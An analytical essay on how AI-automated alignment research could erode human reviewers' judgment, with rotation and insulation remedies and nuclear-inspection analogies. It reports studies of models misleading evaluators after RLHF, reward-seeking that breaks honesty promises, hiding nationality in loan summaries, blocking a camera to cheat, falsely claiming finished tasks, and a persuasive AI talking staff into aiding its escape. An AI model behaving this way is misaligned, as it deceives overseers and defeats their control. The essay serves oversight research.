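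An AI researcher can teach a reviewer statistics, programming and the kinds of flaw it knows about, but it is much less likely to teach them to notice flaws that it misses itself. For example, if it never considers answer length when it designs an honesty test, it probably won't mention length when it teaches someone to review one. The reviewer may become better at research in general without getting better at catching this AI's mistakes.

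Practice on experiments with planted flaws would help reviewers, especially if people or a different AI planted the flaws. Bainbridge noted that a training simulator can't include faults nobody knows about. Practice should therefore teach general strategies as well as responses to specific faults. For example, a reviewer could learn to list everything that differs between two versions of a model before reading the AI's explanation of the result. In the honesty experiment, that list would include the length of the answers.

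## Whether small losses of judgment compound over a research programme

A reviewer who misses slightly more flaws each year does little harm to any single result. But in a staged programme, each round's accepted work helps to build and assess the next AI, so small losses could add up. The argument that they would rests on four claims:

1. Changes in a reviewer carry over from one round to the next.
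2. The changes tend towards approval.
3. Nothing outside the review corrects the resulting mistakes in time.
4. Accepted results shape the next AI and the standards that reviewers apply in the next round.

### Ten rounds of review

Suppose each round contains one serious flaw, and reviewers start out catching 90% of such flaws. If they keep catching 90%, they miss an average of one flaw over ten rounds.

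Now suppose their catch rate falls by a twentieth of itself each round. In round k it is

90% × 0.95^(k − 1)

which gives 85.5% in the second round and about 57% in the tenth. Over ten rounds these reviewers miss about 2.8 flaws. The chance that they catch every flaw drops from 35% to about 3.5%. More than two fifths of the expected misses come in the last three rounds, when the AI is most capable and a mistake could do the most damage.

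This assumes that each round brings one new flaw, whatever happened before. But an accepted flaw can cause others. A faulty honesty test, for example, could distort the results of every later study that uses it. The table shows what happens if each accepted flaw adds, on average, half a flaw to every later round.

| Catch rate | Flaws accepted if they cause no others | Flaws accepted if each adds half a flaw to every later round |
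|---|---|---|
| Steady at 90% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Falling by a twentieth each round | 2.8 | 5.3 |

Reviewers whose judgment stays good catch most of the extra flaws, so the total hardly rises. When reviewers' judgment declines, the total almost doubles, and by the tenth round they face about three serious flaws instead of one.

All these rates are invented. Real losses could be much smaller, or reviewers could improve, so the calculation is useful only for seeing how much the result depends on each of the four claims.

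### Do the changes last from round to round?

The claim that small losses of judgment compound has the least direct support. Studies have found that people absorb an AI's bias or pay less attention within a single session, but few have tracked people for longer. Some of the longer studies are fairly reassuring. People who judged news with an AI seemed to recover much of their lost accuracy between sessions, and the Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after they stopped using AI.

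If the declining reviewers recovered enough before each new round to close half of the gap to 90%, their catch rate would level off at about 86%, and they would miss 1.3 flaws over ten rounds instead of 2.8.

However, reviewers in a busy programme may never get a real break from the AI. Changes in their judgment can also last after everyone has forgotten them, because people write them into checklists, definitions and standard tests. If reviewers adopt an AI's narrow definition of deception in the second round, a new colleague may learn it from the review guidelines in the fifth. The loss of judgment can therefore be permanent across the programme even if each reviewer would recover after a month away.

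### Do the changes favour approval?

If contact with AI made some reviewers stricter and others more lenient, the average catch rate might stay close to 90%. Losses compound only if most of the changes go the same way.

One reason to expect this is that developers often train AI on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then train the first to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

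Wen et al. (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly any more accurate. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

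The study has serious problems, though. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined its code and found that the training software cut the stories very short. For about 87% of the questions, the model couldn't see enough of the story to work out the answer. The second model, which scored the answers, didn't see the story at all. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

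Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but they may be more relevant to training in which nothing rewards being right. If a model can't work out the answer and its judge can't check it, the model can score higher only by sounding better. Training an AI researcher on conceptual questions could come close to this. Even then, the effect may be fragile. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling.

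More recent evidence comes from models trained with automated graders, programs that score a model's work. Graders usually reward what developers want, so a model that tries to please its grader usually behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

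They then gave both copies coding tasks that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding completion | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

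The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. On 14 other sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

This training run included no safety training and used a program as the grader, so the results don't show how a released model would treat human reviewers. They do suggest how the effects of lenient review could compound. Once reviewers stop asking a particular question, an AI researcher trained to win their acceptance is no longer penalised for submitting work they would previously have rejected on that point.

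Neither study followed reviewers over time, so both are evidence about AI outputs rather than about lasting changes in people. Better-looking reports might still make reviewers more approving, since people who rarely see an obvious failure have little reason to stay suspicious. Deference and lack of practice could have the same effect even if the AI's training didn't contribute. But a scandal could make a whole team stricter for years. A drift towards approval is more likely than not, but nobody has measured it in research review.

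### Training that stops long schemes from paying

Developers could also change training so that an AI gains nothing later from influencing its reviewers now. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to do this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose actions that bring the most reward over a whole sequence of steps. Training therefore favours the action with the highest value of

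reward now + expected later rewards

If a single training sequence covers several reports, training can reinforce an early action because it makes later rewards easier to earn. Suppose an AI researcher introduces a loose definition of deception in one report, and its later reports score better because reviewers have adopted the definition. Training will then strengthen the habit that led to the loose definition, even if the AI never planned anything.

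MONA removes the later rewards and instead uses

reward now + overseer's approval

where the approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn to do things that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help. It earns nothing from the loose definition's later effect on reviewers.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which made poor programs look good. With MONA, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones.

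In another setting, a model summarised loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did not do this, and scored about as well as possible without that information.

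The third setting was a simple game in which the player was meant to push one box into a hole. Ordinary training produced a player that blocked the camera watching the hole and pushed in two boxes, but MONA prevented this too.

MONA's drawback is that an AI won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which made a famous move that top players at first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because those systems can still do only limited harm.

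Performance may fall much further when the overseer is imperfect. In the published results for the box game, ordinary training produced cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with a trained approximation. The best version never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might close much of the gap.

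MONA also doesn't stop an AI from misleading its overseer within a single step. An AI researcher could still learn to write one very persuasive but wrong report, because it would get approval for that report straight away. The overseer also has to judge each step by its expected effects, before seeing the actual ones. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, the hidden signals about nationality returned.

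MONA therefore depends more on the overseer's judgment than ordinary training does. It removes one reason for an AI to change its reviewers, but they can still change for other reasons. If they become too trusting or get out of practice, MONA will train the AI to satisfy their poorer judgment.

### Would anything else correct the mistakes?

Even if reviewers miss a flaw, someone may notice it later, when an experiment fails or the AI misbehaves in use. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why flaws may be harder to spot in safety research done by AI than in human research. For example, training an AI on human approval leaves the mistakes that people overlook, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

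AI researchers may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test could learn its purpose from the name. Reviewers also have to hurry because there is so much work to check, and when an overall safety assessment draws on a huge number of studies, it is hard to tell which ones depend on the same assumption. The case for a very advanced AI's safety may also rely on arguments that people can't follow at all.

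These arguments mostly lack experimental support, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. They report, for instance, that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Running the code would expose most of these false claims. The five reasons matter more for work that nobody can check by running it.

Further research is also less likely to correct errors in such work. Repeated testing eventually rid physics of the aether, but Bowkis and colleagues think that repeated research corrects errors less effectively in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

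Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off in alignment between direct feedback and safe feedback. A company that wants an AI to make money can first let it trade with imaginary money, then with real money. The company learns more and risks more at each step, but it can survive even large losses. But nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then adjust the training. Researchers can use safer substitutes, such as whether the work looks good to human evaluators, but they learn less from them.

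A commenter on Griffin's note replied that AI has so far improved in small, frequent steps. If that continues, a flaw in safety research might cause minor trouble in one model before it causes a disaster in a much stronger one. Even modest correction would help. Suppose people discover 30% of the accepted flaws left over from earlier rounds in each new round. If flaws don't cause further flaws, the declining reviewers would end with about 1.2 undiscovered flaws instead of 2.8.

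But minor trouble helps correct reviewers' mistakes only if it comes from the flaws they miss and someone traces it back to the research. A method that fails only when an AI has a real chance to escape human control may never cause minor trouble. The claim that nothing corrects mistakes in time is too strong for code and ordinary experiments, but it is hard to dispute for judgments about how a much more capable AI will behave.

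### Letting benchmarks decide

A programme could avoid some of the problem by using benchmark scores instead of a reviewer's opinion to decide whether a method works. The most developed example is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. The agents proposed training methods and tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks per problem. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents to test whether the improvements carried over.

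On all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

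A benchmark's scoring rule stays the same however long people have worked with the AI. The catch rate should therefore stay steady for flaws that the benchmark measures well, and the losses in the ten-round calculation would not occur. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of those attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring or choose only its best runs. Højmark and colleagues are worried about this kind of AI.

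People still made many of the important decisions. They chose the ten problems, picked the benchmarks, and read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it. They also had to choose enough different benchmarks, since improving the score on one did not improve results elsewhere.

They also decided what to count as a side effect. Each method had to pass a check for damage to the model's general abilities, and all ten reported methods passed. Yet all ten lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With only 200 test questions, the check could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues disclose this, but a reviewer who saw only "passed" might assume that nothing had got worse.

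Decisions about what to measure come up again in every round, because benchmarks become too easy as models improve and someone has to replace them. Nobody can write a benchmark for a failure they haven't thought of. Benchmarks can take over much of routine review, but people still have to make these decisions, where a loss of judgment is hardest to detect.

### How accepted work shapes the next AI

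An accepted paper in an AI research programme can directly change the next AI, whereas in most fields a paper affects later work only if other people choose to use it. Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

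If an AI's training data can do that much good, a mistake in the audit can do a lot of harm, because the next AI learns whatever improves its score. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to eventually invent the metrics as well. A flaw in a metric would then affect all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

Accepting a bad metric will do more harm than accepting many other flaws, because a bad metric makes later work look successful. If a training method doesn't work, the next team to use it will probably find out. But if reviewers accept a measure of deception that ignores omissions, a later AI could learn to leave out bad news instead of lying about it, and its measured deception would fall to zero. Reviewers would see a string of improvements and come to trust both the metric and the AI more.

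The claim that accepted results shape the next round of research is well supported for metrics and training data, but weaker for the many results that nobody builds on. How much this adds overall depends on how often reviewers accept a bad metric, and there are no figures for that.

### Handing the work to trustworthy AIs

The same influence could work in the programme's favour if each AI makes the next one better at finding mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He argues that the first AIs people hand the work to need only be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so. He calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference", within which errors shrink from one generation to the next.

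Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at above 90%, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. This assumes that people have already ruled out scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests very misleading. Greenblatt also considers a rushed handover hugely risky, and would much prefer more time for safety work.

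If people do hand safety work over to AIs, Greenblatt wants them to do it soon after AIs become capable enough, at roughly the level of top human experts. AIs that are only just capable enough are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. An early hand-over would also leave less time for reviewers' judgment to decline. After three rounds of the ten-round calculation, the declining reviewers would have missed about 0.43 flaws, compared with 0.3 for steady ones.

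But people would have to make the right decision about handing over. They would need to test AIs on work they can check, then judge whether the results also hold for strategy and conceptual research, which they can't check. Greenblatt expects that they may have to act on a best guess, without confidence that the AIs are good enough. If the AIs were weak at some tasks, such as strategic decisions, people could keep those for a while. But after a full hand-over they would no longer be checking the work, so a mistaken hand-over would be very hard to reverse.

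Deference is especially dangerous here because reviewers used to accepting an AI's work may consider it ready for handover too early, and its long record on checkable tasks would seem to support them. Greenblatt worries about the opposite bias, that companies will delay handover because it sounds frightening while they continue to build more capable AI. Either way, a programme would do well to write down its conditions for handover at the start, while its reviewers' judgment is still fresh, and to ask people who have not worked with the AI whether it meets them.

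## Rotating reviewers

A research programme can rotate its reviewers, replacing each one after a fixed period of contact with the AI, to limit how far any one reviewer's judgment declines.

A new reviewer hasn't watched the AI get hundreds of results right, so they are less likely to trust it out of habit. They may also know how other research groups define deception or test for it, and can ask why this programme does it differently.

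Rotation is probably most useful against deference that builds up slowly as a reviewer works with the AI. It helps less when the AI has influenced how reviewers frame questions, because a newcomer may find the AI's definitions already written into the review guidelines. It does little for deskilling, because reviewers who leave get back into practice only if they do research themselves. The programme may also lose the people who learned to do research before AI did most of it.

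Rotation also works only if judgment declines slowly. In the flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues, people became inattentive after about 20 minutes, and a new reviewer might do the same on their first day. If every reviewer's catch rate fell from 90% to 80% almost immediately and stayed there, the programme would accept two flaws in ten rounds with or without rotation.

### Fresh reviewers or experienced ones

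In the ten-round calculation, reviewers who stay throughout miss about 2.8 flaws as their catch rate slowly falls from 90%. If new reviewers take over after every third round, each group catches 90%, then 85.5%, then 81.2% of flaws, and so misses

0.10 + 0.145 + 0.188 ≈ 0.43

Together, the first three groups miss about 1.3 flaws. A fourth group, which starts in the tenth round, misses another 0.1, bringing the total to about 1.4, half as many as without rotation.

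But newcomers don't know which earlier experiments failed, which tests are unreliable or which mistakes the AI researcher usually makes. The table shows what happens if this inexperience lowers their starting catch rate to 80%.

| Reviewers | Flaws accepted over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Same people throughout | 2.8 |
| New group every three rounds, always starting at 90% | 1.4 |
| Replacements catch 80% in their first round, then do as well as the original group did | 1.7 |
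| Replacements start at 80% and decline from there | 2.1 |
| Every group, including the original one, starts at 80% and declines | 2.4 |

New reviewers' inexperience can therefore cancel much of the benefit of rotation. If replacements started below about 69% and declined from there, the programme would do better to keep its original reviewers.

Very short terms can also let more flaws through, because nearly every reviewer is a beginner. If newcomers do badly in their first round and then catch up, replacing everyone after every round lets through 1.9 flaws, compared with 1.7 for three-round terms.

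The calculation leaves out false alarms. A new reviewer may reject a sound method because it is unfamiliar, and someone then has to spend time finding out that nothing was wrong.

### Rotation in auditing

Financial auditors also have to stay independent of people they may work with for years. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner who leads the audit of a listed company to give up that role after five years. The European Union goes further and makes listed companies change their audit firm, normally after ten years at most.

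A new audit partner at the same firm inherits its files, methods and colleagues, while a new audit firm brings its own methods but has to learn about the company from the beginning. Accounting researchers still disagree about whether either kind of rotation improves audits. An AI research programme could likewise replace individual reviewers or hand the whole review to another organisation.

Besides requiring auditors to rotate, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* covers other services that would compromise an accountant's independence if sold to a company they audit. Similarly, rotating reviewers doesn't remove a conflict of interest if the old and new reviewers both own shares in the AI company whose research they approve.

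### Term limits for nuclear inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has changed its limit on how long inspectors can stay at one site several times. Since 1978 it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they see the staff they inspect almost every day. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) gives the history. Congress was concerned that inspectors would lose their objectivity through this contact, and the NRC at first limited them to three years at a site. It extended the limit to five years in 1981, when moving was expensive and many inspectors were leaving.

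In 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, objected to compulsory moves. It found that the moves were likely to drive out experienced inspectors, and that an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant. Under a three-year limit, an inspector might be fully proficient for only one year. The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984, then returned to a five-year limit in 1988 to keep inspectors objective, get a fresh look at each plant and send experienced people back to its offices.

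The later extensions had more to do with money and staffing. A seven-year pilot grew out of a budget proposal to save $1.75 million. In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten, which *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) attributes to continued difficulty in filling the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) explains that inspectors live near the plants they oversee, so the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years. Human reviewers working with AI researchers could probably change projects without moving house, but a programme may still struggle to find enough qualified people.

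This history provides more evidence about the costs of rotation than about its benefits. Callan wrote that the five-year policy "appears to have contributed to maintaining objectivity", but did not compare inspectors who had served for different lengths of time.

By November 1997, according to Callan's figures, inspectors below senior rank had spent an average of 1.4 years at their current plant, down from 1.8 in 1994, so many were probably still learning how it worked. The share leaving the resident programme each year had doubled, from 11% to 22%. New recruits often went to a site within six months of joining the agency and finished qualifying on the job. When people already leave this quickly, a strict term limit mainly removes the few who know a plant well.

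An AI research programme with short rounds could have a similar problem, because its reviewers might have to leave just as they were becoming useful. If a new AI arrived every four months, reviewers who left after three rounds would have served for a year, and the GAO thought an inspector needed at least that long to learn a plant.

The NRC has other ways to protect inspectors' judgment. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and requires managers to record each inspector's objectivity in an annual review. Managers look at whether inspectors verify what a plant tells them and whether the facts support their findings. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism", so an inspector who objects to everything would not meet the standard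 either.

Reviewers could likewise spend a week each year reviewing another company's AI research. This would give them something to compare their own programme with, without losing much experience. But such visits are easy to postpone. The NRC gave itself a red rating for 2025 on inspectors' "objectivity through diverse experience", and attributed it to a government shutdown.

### Staggered terms and second terms

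A programme can replace its reviewers gradually instead of all at once. Suppose a third of them leave after each round and the team splits the work evenly. In the ten-round calculation where newcomers start by catching 90% of flaws, the team still accepts about 1.4 flaws, but it always includes people who know the programme's history. It also avoids rounds in which everyone is near the end of their term and catches only 81% of flaws.

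Staggering the rotations also lets a newcomer and a longer-serving reviewer judge the same result separately. If only the newcomer objects, they may have misunderstood the experiment, or the longer-serving reviewer may have stopped noticing a problem. Someone can then investigate, provided both reviewers wrote down their verdicts before discussing them.

Reviewers could also return after a break, when they would need less training than someone new. The Norwegian colonoscopy study is mildly encouraging, since doctors showed no significant loss of skill after they stopped using AI. If breaks restored reviewers' judgment completely, two teams could take turns and accept about 1.5 flaws over ten rounds, even if the second team caught only 80% of flaws in its first round.

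The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) advises that inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities should not normally return to the same facility, even after working elsewhere. At power plants, however, a 2024 revision to the NRC's rules lets senior managers approve several terms at the same site, even consecutive ones.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated a complaint about an inspector who completed a term at one plant, then worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving the company that ran it. The inspector later became a resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. The investigators found no breach of policy but called the NRC's guidance inconsistent because it allowed repeat terms while keeping a seven-year limit meant to protect objectivity.

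A reviewer's break from AI could easily be incomplete. Someone who leaves the review team but uses the same AI every day in their next job may come back with the same habits.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company may also need rotation. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices.

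Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. It does not appear to have announced any limit on how long the same people can serve as evaluators. The arrangement is new, so the lack of a limit matters less today than it will in a few years.

The evaluators' work depends heavily on judgment. METR reported in November that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't see this evidence, so they can't tell whether the evaluators have come to interpret it the way Anthropic's staff do. A second team with the same access could check, which makes rotation more valuable here than in research with public data.

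But a new team might not be much more independent than the old one. SE Gyges (2026) criticised the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, before the team's access was announced. Gyges rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between embedded evaluators and the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would generally count as having a conflict of interest. Rotation ends an evaluator's daily contact with a company, but replacements from the same social circle may have friends there too.

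### What newcomers learn from the people they replace

The main weakness of rotation is that newcomers have to learn the job from somebody. The handover can be thorough. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025), an inspector leaving a power plant should spend at least a week on site with their replacement, who reads two years of inspection reports and discusses possible findings that are still open. At fuel facilities, the two inspectors typically overlap for about three months.

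A good handover shortens the period when a newcomer misses flaws through inexperience. It also teaches them what their predecessor thought was worth checking and, by omission, what wasn't.

If the guidelines already contain the AI's narrow definition of deception, which ignores omissions, new reviewers learn it as the standard one and may never hear of another. If they look for an outside standard in recent papers, they may find the same definition there, because AI researchers helped write the papers.

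To include this inheritance in the ten-round calculation, suppose each new group starts halfway between 90% and the previous group's final catch rate. The second group then starts at about 86% and the fourth at about 83%, and the programme accepts 1.8 flaws instead of 1.4. Rotation still helps, but less, because each new group starts with a slightly lower catch rate than the one before.

The programme could reduce this effect by having newcomers judge a sample of old results from the raw data before they read the guidelines or meet their predecessors. Some of their objections would be beginners' mistakes, but if several newcomers independently asked why omissions didn't count as deception, the programme would have good reason to reopen the question.

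Where departing reviewers go also matters. The NRC wanted its former residents to bring their experience to its offices. An AI research programme might similarly promote experienced reviewers to write guidelines and train recruits. That would preserve what they know, but any distortion in their judgment would then affect more people than it did when they were reviewing.

### Recruits who already use the same AI

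Even a reviewer who is new to the programme may have used its AI for years. Most people qualified to review alignment research are likely to be researchers or engineers, and many will already use the same model, or a similar one, to write code and summarise papers. They may have picked up its vocabulary and learned to trust it before they start reviewing.

Suppose judgment also declines outside the programme, but half as fast, losing 2.5% of its current level each round. Recruits who join in the tenth round would then start at about 72%. If reviewers were replaced every three rounds, 2.1 flaws would get through, even with no handover to pass on bad habits and no loss from inexperience.

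Using an AI as an assistant may do less harm to a reviewer's judgment than reviewing its finished research. Someone who has to make its code work will run into its mistakes, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who fixed their own errors seemed to learn more. A programme could ask recruits how they have used AI, and prefer those who still run and debug some experiments themselves. It could also recruit statisticians or experimental scientists who have had little contact with the model, but these recruits would need longer to learn alignment research and might start with a catch rate closer to 80%.

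## Keeping some reviewers away from the AI

New reviewers who already use the AI every day bring its habits with them, however short their terms are. A programme can also limit its reviewers' contact with the AI. The limits range from a cap on hours to a ban on reading anything the AI has written.

Keeping reviewers away from the AI mainly protects them from adopting its framing and deferring to it. It does less to preserve their skill, although working without the AI gives them some practice. A programme doesn't have to separate every reviewer from the AI, because even a few separated reviewers can help a lot if they tend to miss different flaws from their colleagues.

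### What an independent second opinion is worth

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If they miss flaws independently, both will miss 20% × 20% = 4%. But reviewers who have learned from the same AI may have the same blind spots. If each misses a share p of the flaws and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as much.

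Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this reasoning to AI auditors that share components with the AI they audit. In their model, some faults fall into a common blind spot and the auditors miss the rest independently. The same model fits the two reviewers if one flaw in nine is invisible to both and each misses 10% of the others. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot then hardly helps:

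| Number of reviewers | Flaws that all of them miss, if independent | Flaws that all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

An insulated reviewer can therefore be much less skilled than their colleagues and still be the better choice for a second opinion. If the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws and the two reviewers' misses are independent, fewer than 12% of flaws get past both as long as the insulated reviewer misses fewer than 60%. That limit falls to 50% if their misses have a correlation of just 0.1. A less skilled reviewer will probably also raise more false alarms, which someone has to resolve.

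Keeping some reviewers away from the AI is unlikely to make their errors completely independent of other reviewers' errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that people write separately also fail separately. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the 27 programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some cases are hard for everyone, so separating reviewers from the AI can only remove the part of the correlation that comes from contact with it.

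Two separate verdicts also let a programme estimate how many flaws both reviewers missed. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) uses a formula of this kind for good papers that reviewers overlook. Applied to flaws, it is

(found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both

Out of 100 flaws, the independent reviewers would both find 64, and each would find 16 that the other missed. The estimate of flaws missed by both is 16 × 16 ÷ 64 = 4, which is correct. The correlated reviewers would both find 72 and each find 8 more, giving an estimate of 0.9 when they had both missed 12. Shared blind spots let more flaws through and make the review look more thorough.

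### Shorter contact and reworded reports

A forum post about AI that is somewhat more persuasive than humans suggests several ways to insulate people from it. The post's main concern is that such an AI could talk staff into helping it escape, but some of the ideas also suit research review.

The weakest option is to limit contact with the AI. The post suggests sending it less than one message every four minutes and taking an hour's break after each hour. This would leave reviewers more time for their own work. But their attention can lapse within a single session, and they can read "no deception found in 500 runs" in seconds.

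A programme could also have a weaker model reword everything the AI researcher writes, which might remove flattery or an overconfident tone. The post adds that developers should not train the AI on people's feedback in this set-up, presumably because the AI could learn ways to persuade that survive the rewording.

Most of the framing would remain even after the second model reworded the text. The model might change the sentence to "the AI did not deceive anyone in any of the 500 runs", which uses the same narrow definition of deception and leaves out the same comparison.

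Rewording can also make a report less accurate. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI models rewrite 60 machine-learning papers without doing any new experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. The rewrites used more words like "robust" and sometimes added interpretations that the results didn't support. This rewriting was meant to raise scores, so simple paraphrasing might do less damage, but someone would still have to compare the paraphrased reports with the originals.

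### Proofs, code and data without the report

A stricter programme could accept only certain kinds of output. The forum post suggests mathematical proofs, code and scientific text, but most framing happens in scientific text, so the rule for reviewers would need to exclude it.

Proofs are the easiest case. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. It relies on a small trusted core, and other programs can check the proofs independently (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). Reviewers can accept a proof without being convinced by the AI's argument or even reading it, but they still have to check what it proves. Rute (2025) mentions that a submitted proof may change the statement of the theorem or assume extra axioms.

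People can also write the explanation themselves. At the AI company Axiom, an AI system produces the complete Lean proof and human mathematicians then write the academic account of it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

Reviewers can check claims about AI safety in a similar way by working from code and raw data, though few of these claims are theorems. In the earlier example of 500 office tasks, the model left a failed check out of its summary 15 times. A reviewer given only the transcripts and asked how often the model misleads its users would have to decide for themselves whether those omissions count as misleading. But the AI researcher would still have chosen the tasks. Comments and file names in its code may also describe a test as a measure of honesty, so someone should remove these descriptions before the review.

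### Separating those who talk to the AI from those who decide

The forum post's main recommendation is to let only a few designated people, called "model whisperers", talk to a newly trained AI. They could not change code or access rights, or move to other jobs in the company. Each would work with a partner from a very different background, and the AI would keep no long-term memory of who they were. The company would rescreen them every few months.

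In a research programme, the people who question the AI researcher could likewise have no vote on its results. They might ask it how an experiment works, then pass the answer on to reviewers who have never dealt with the AI.

The post assumes that an AI persuades people gradually, and that if it persuades Alice of something, she can't then persuade Bob in the same way. This may be reasonable for an AI that relies on charm or long conversations, but it is much less reasonable for framing, because Alice can pass on a narrow definition of deception in one sentence without meaning to persuade anyone. Whoever summarises the AI's work can pass a distortion on to the people who make the decisions, just as a departing reviewer can pass one on to their replacement.

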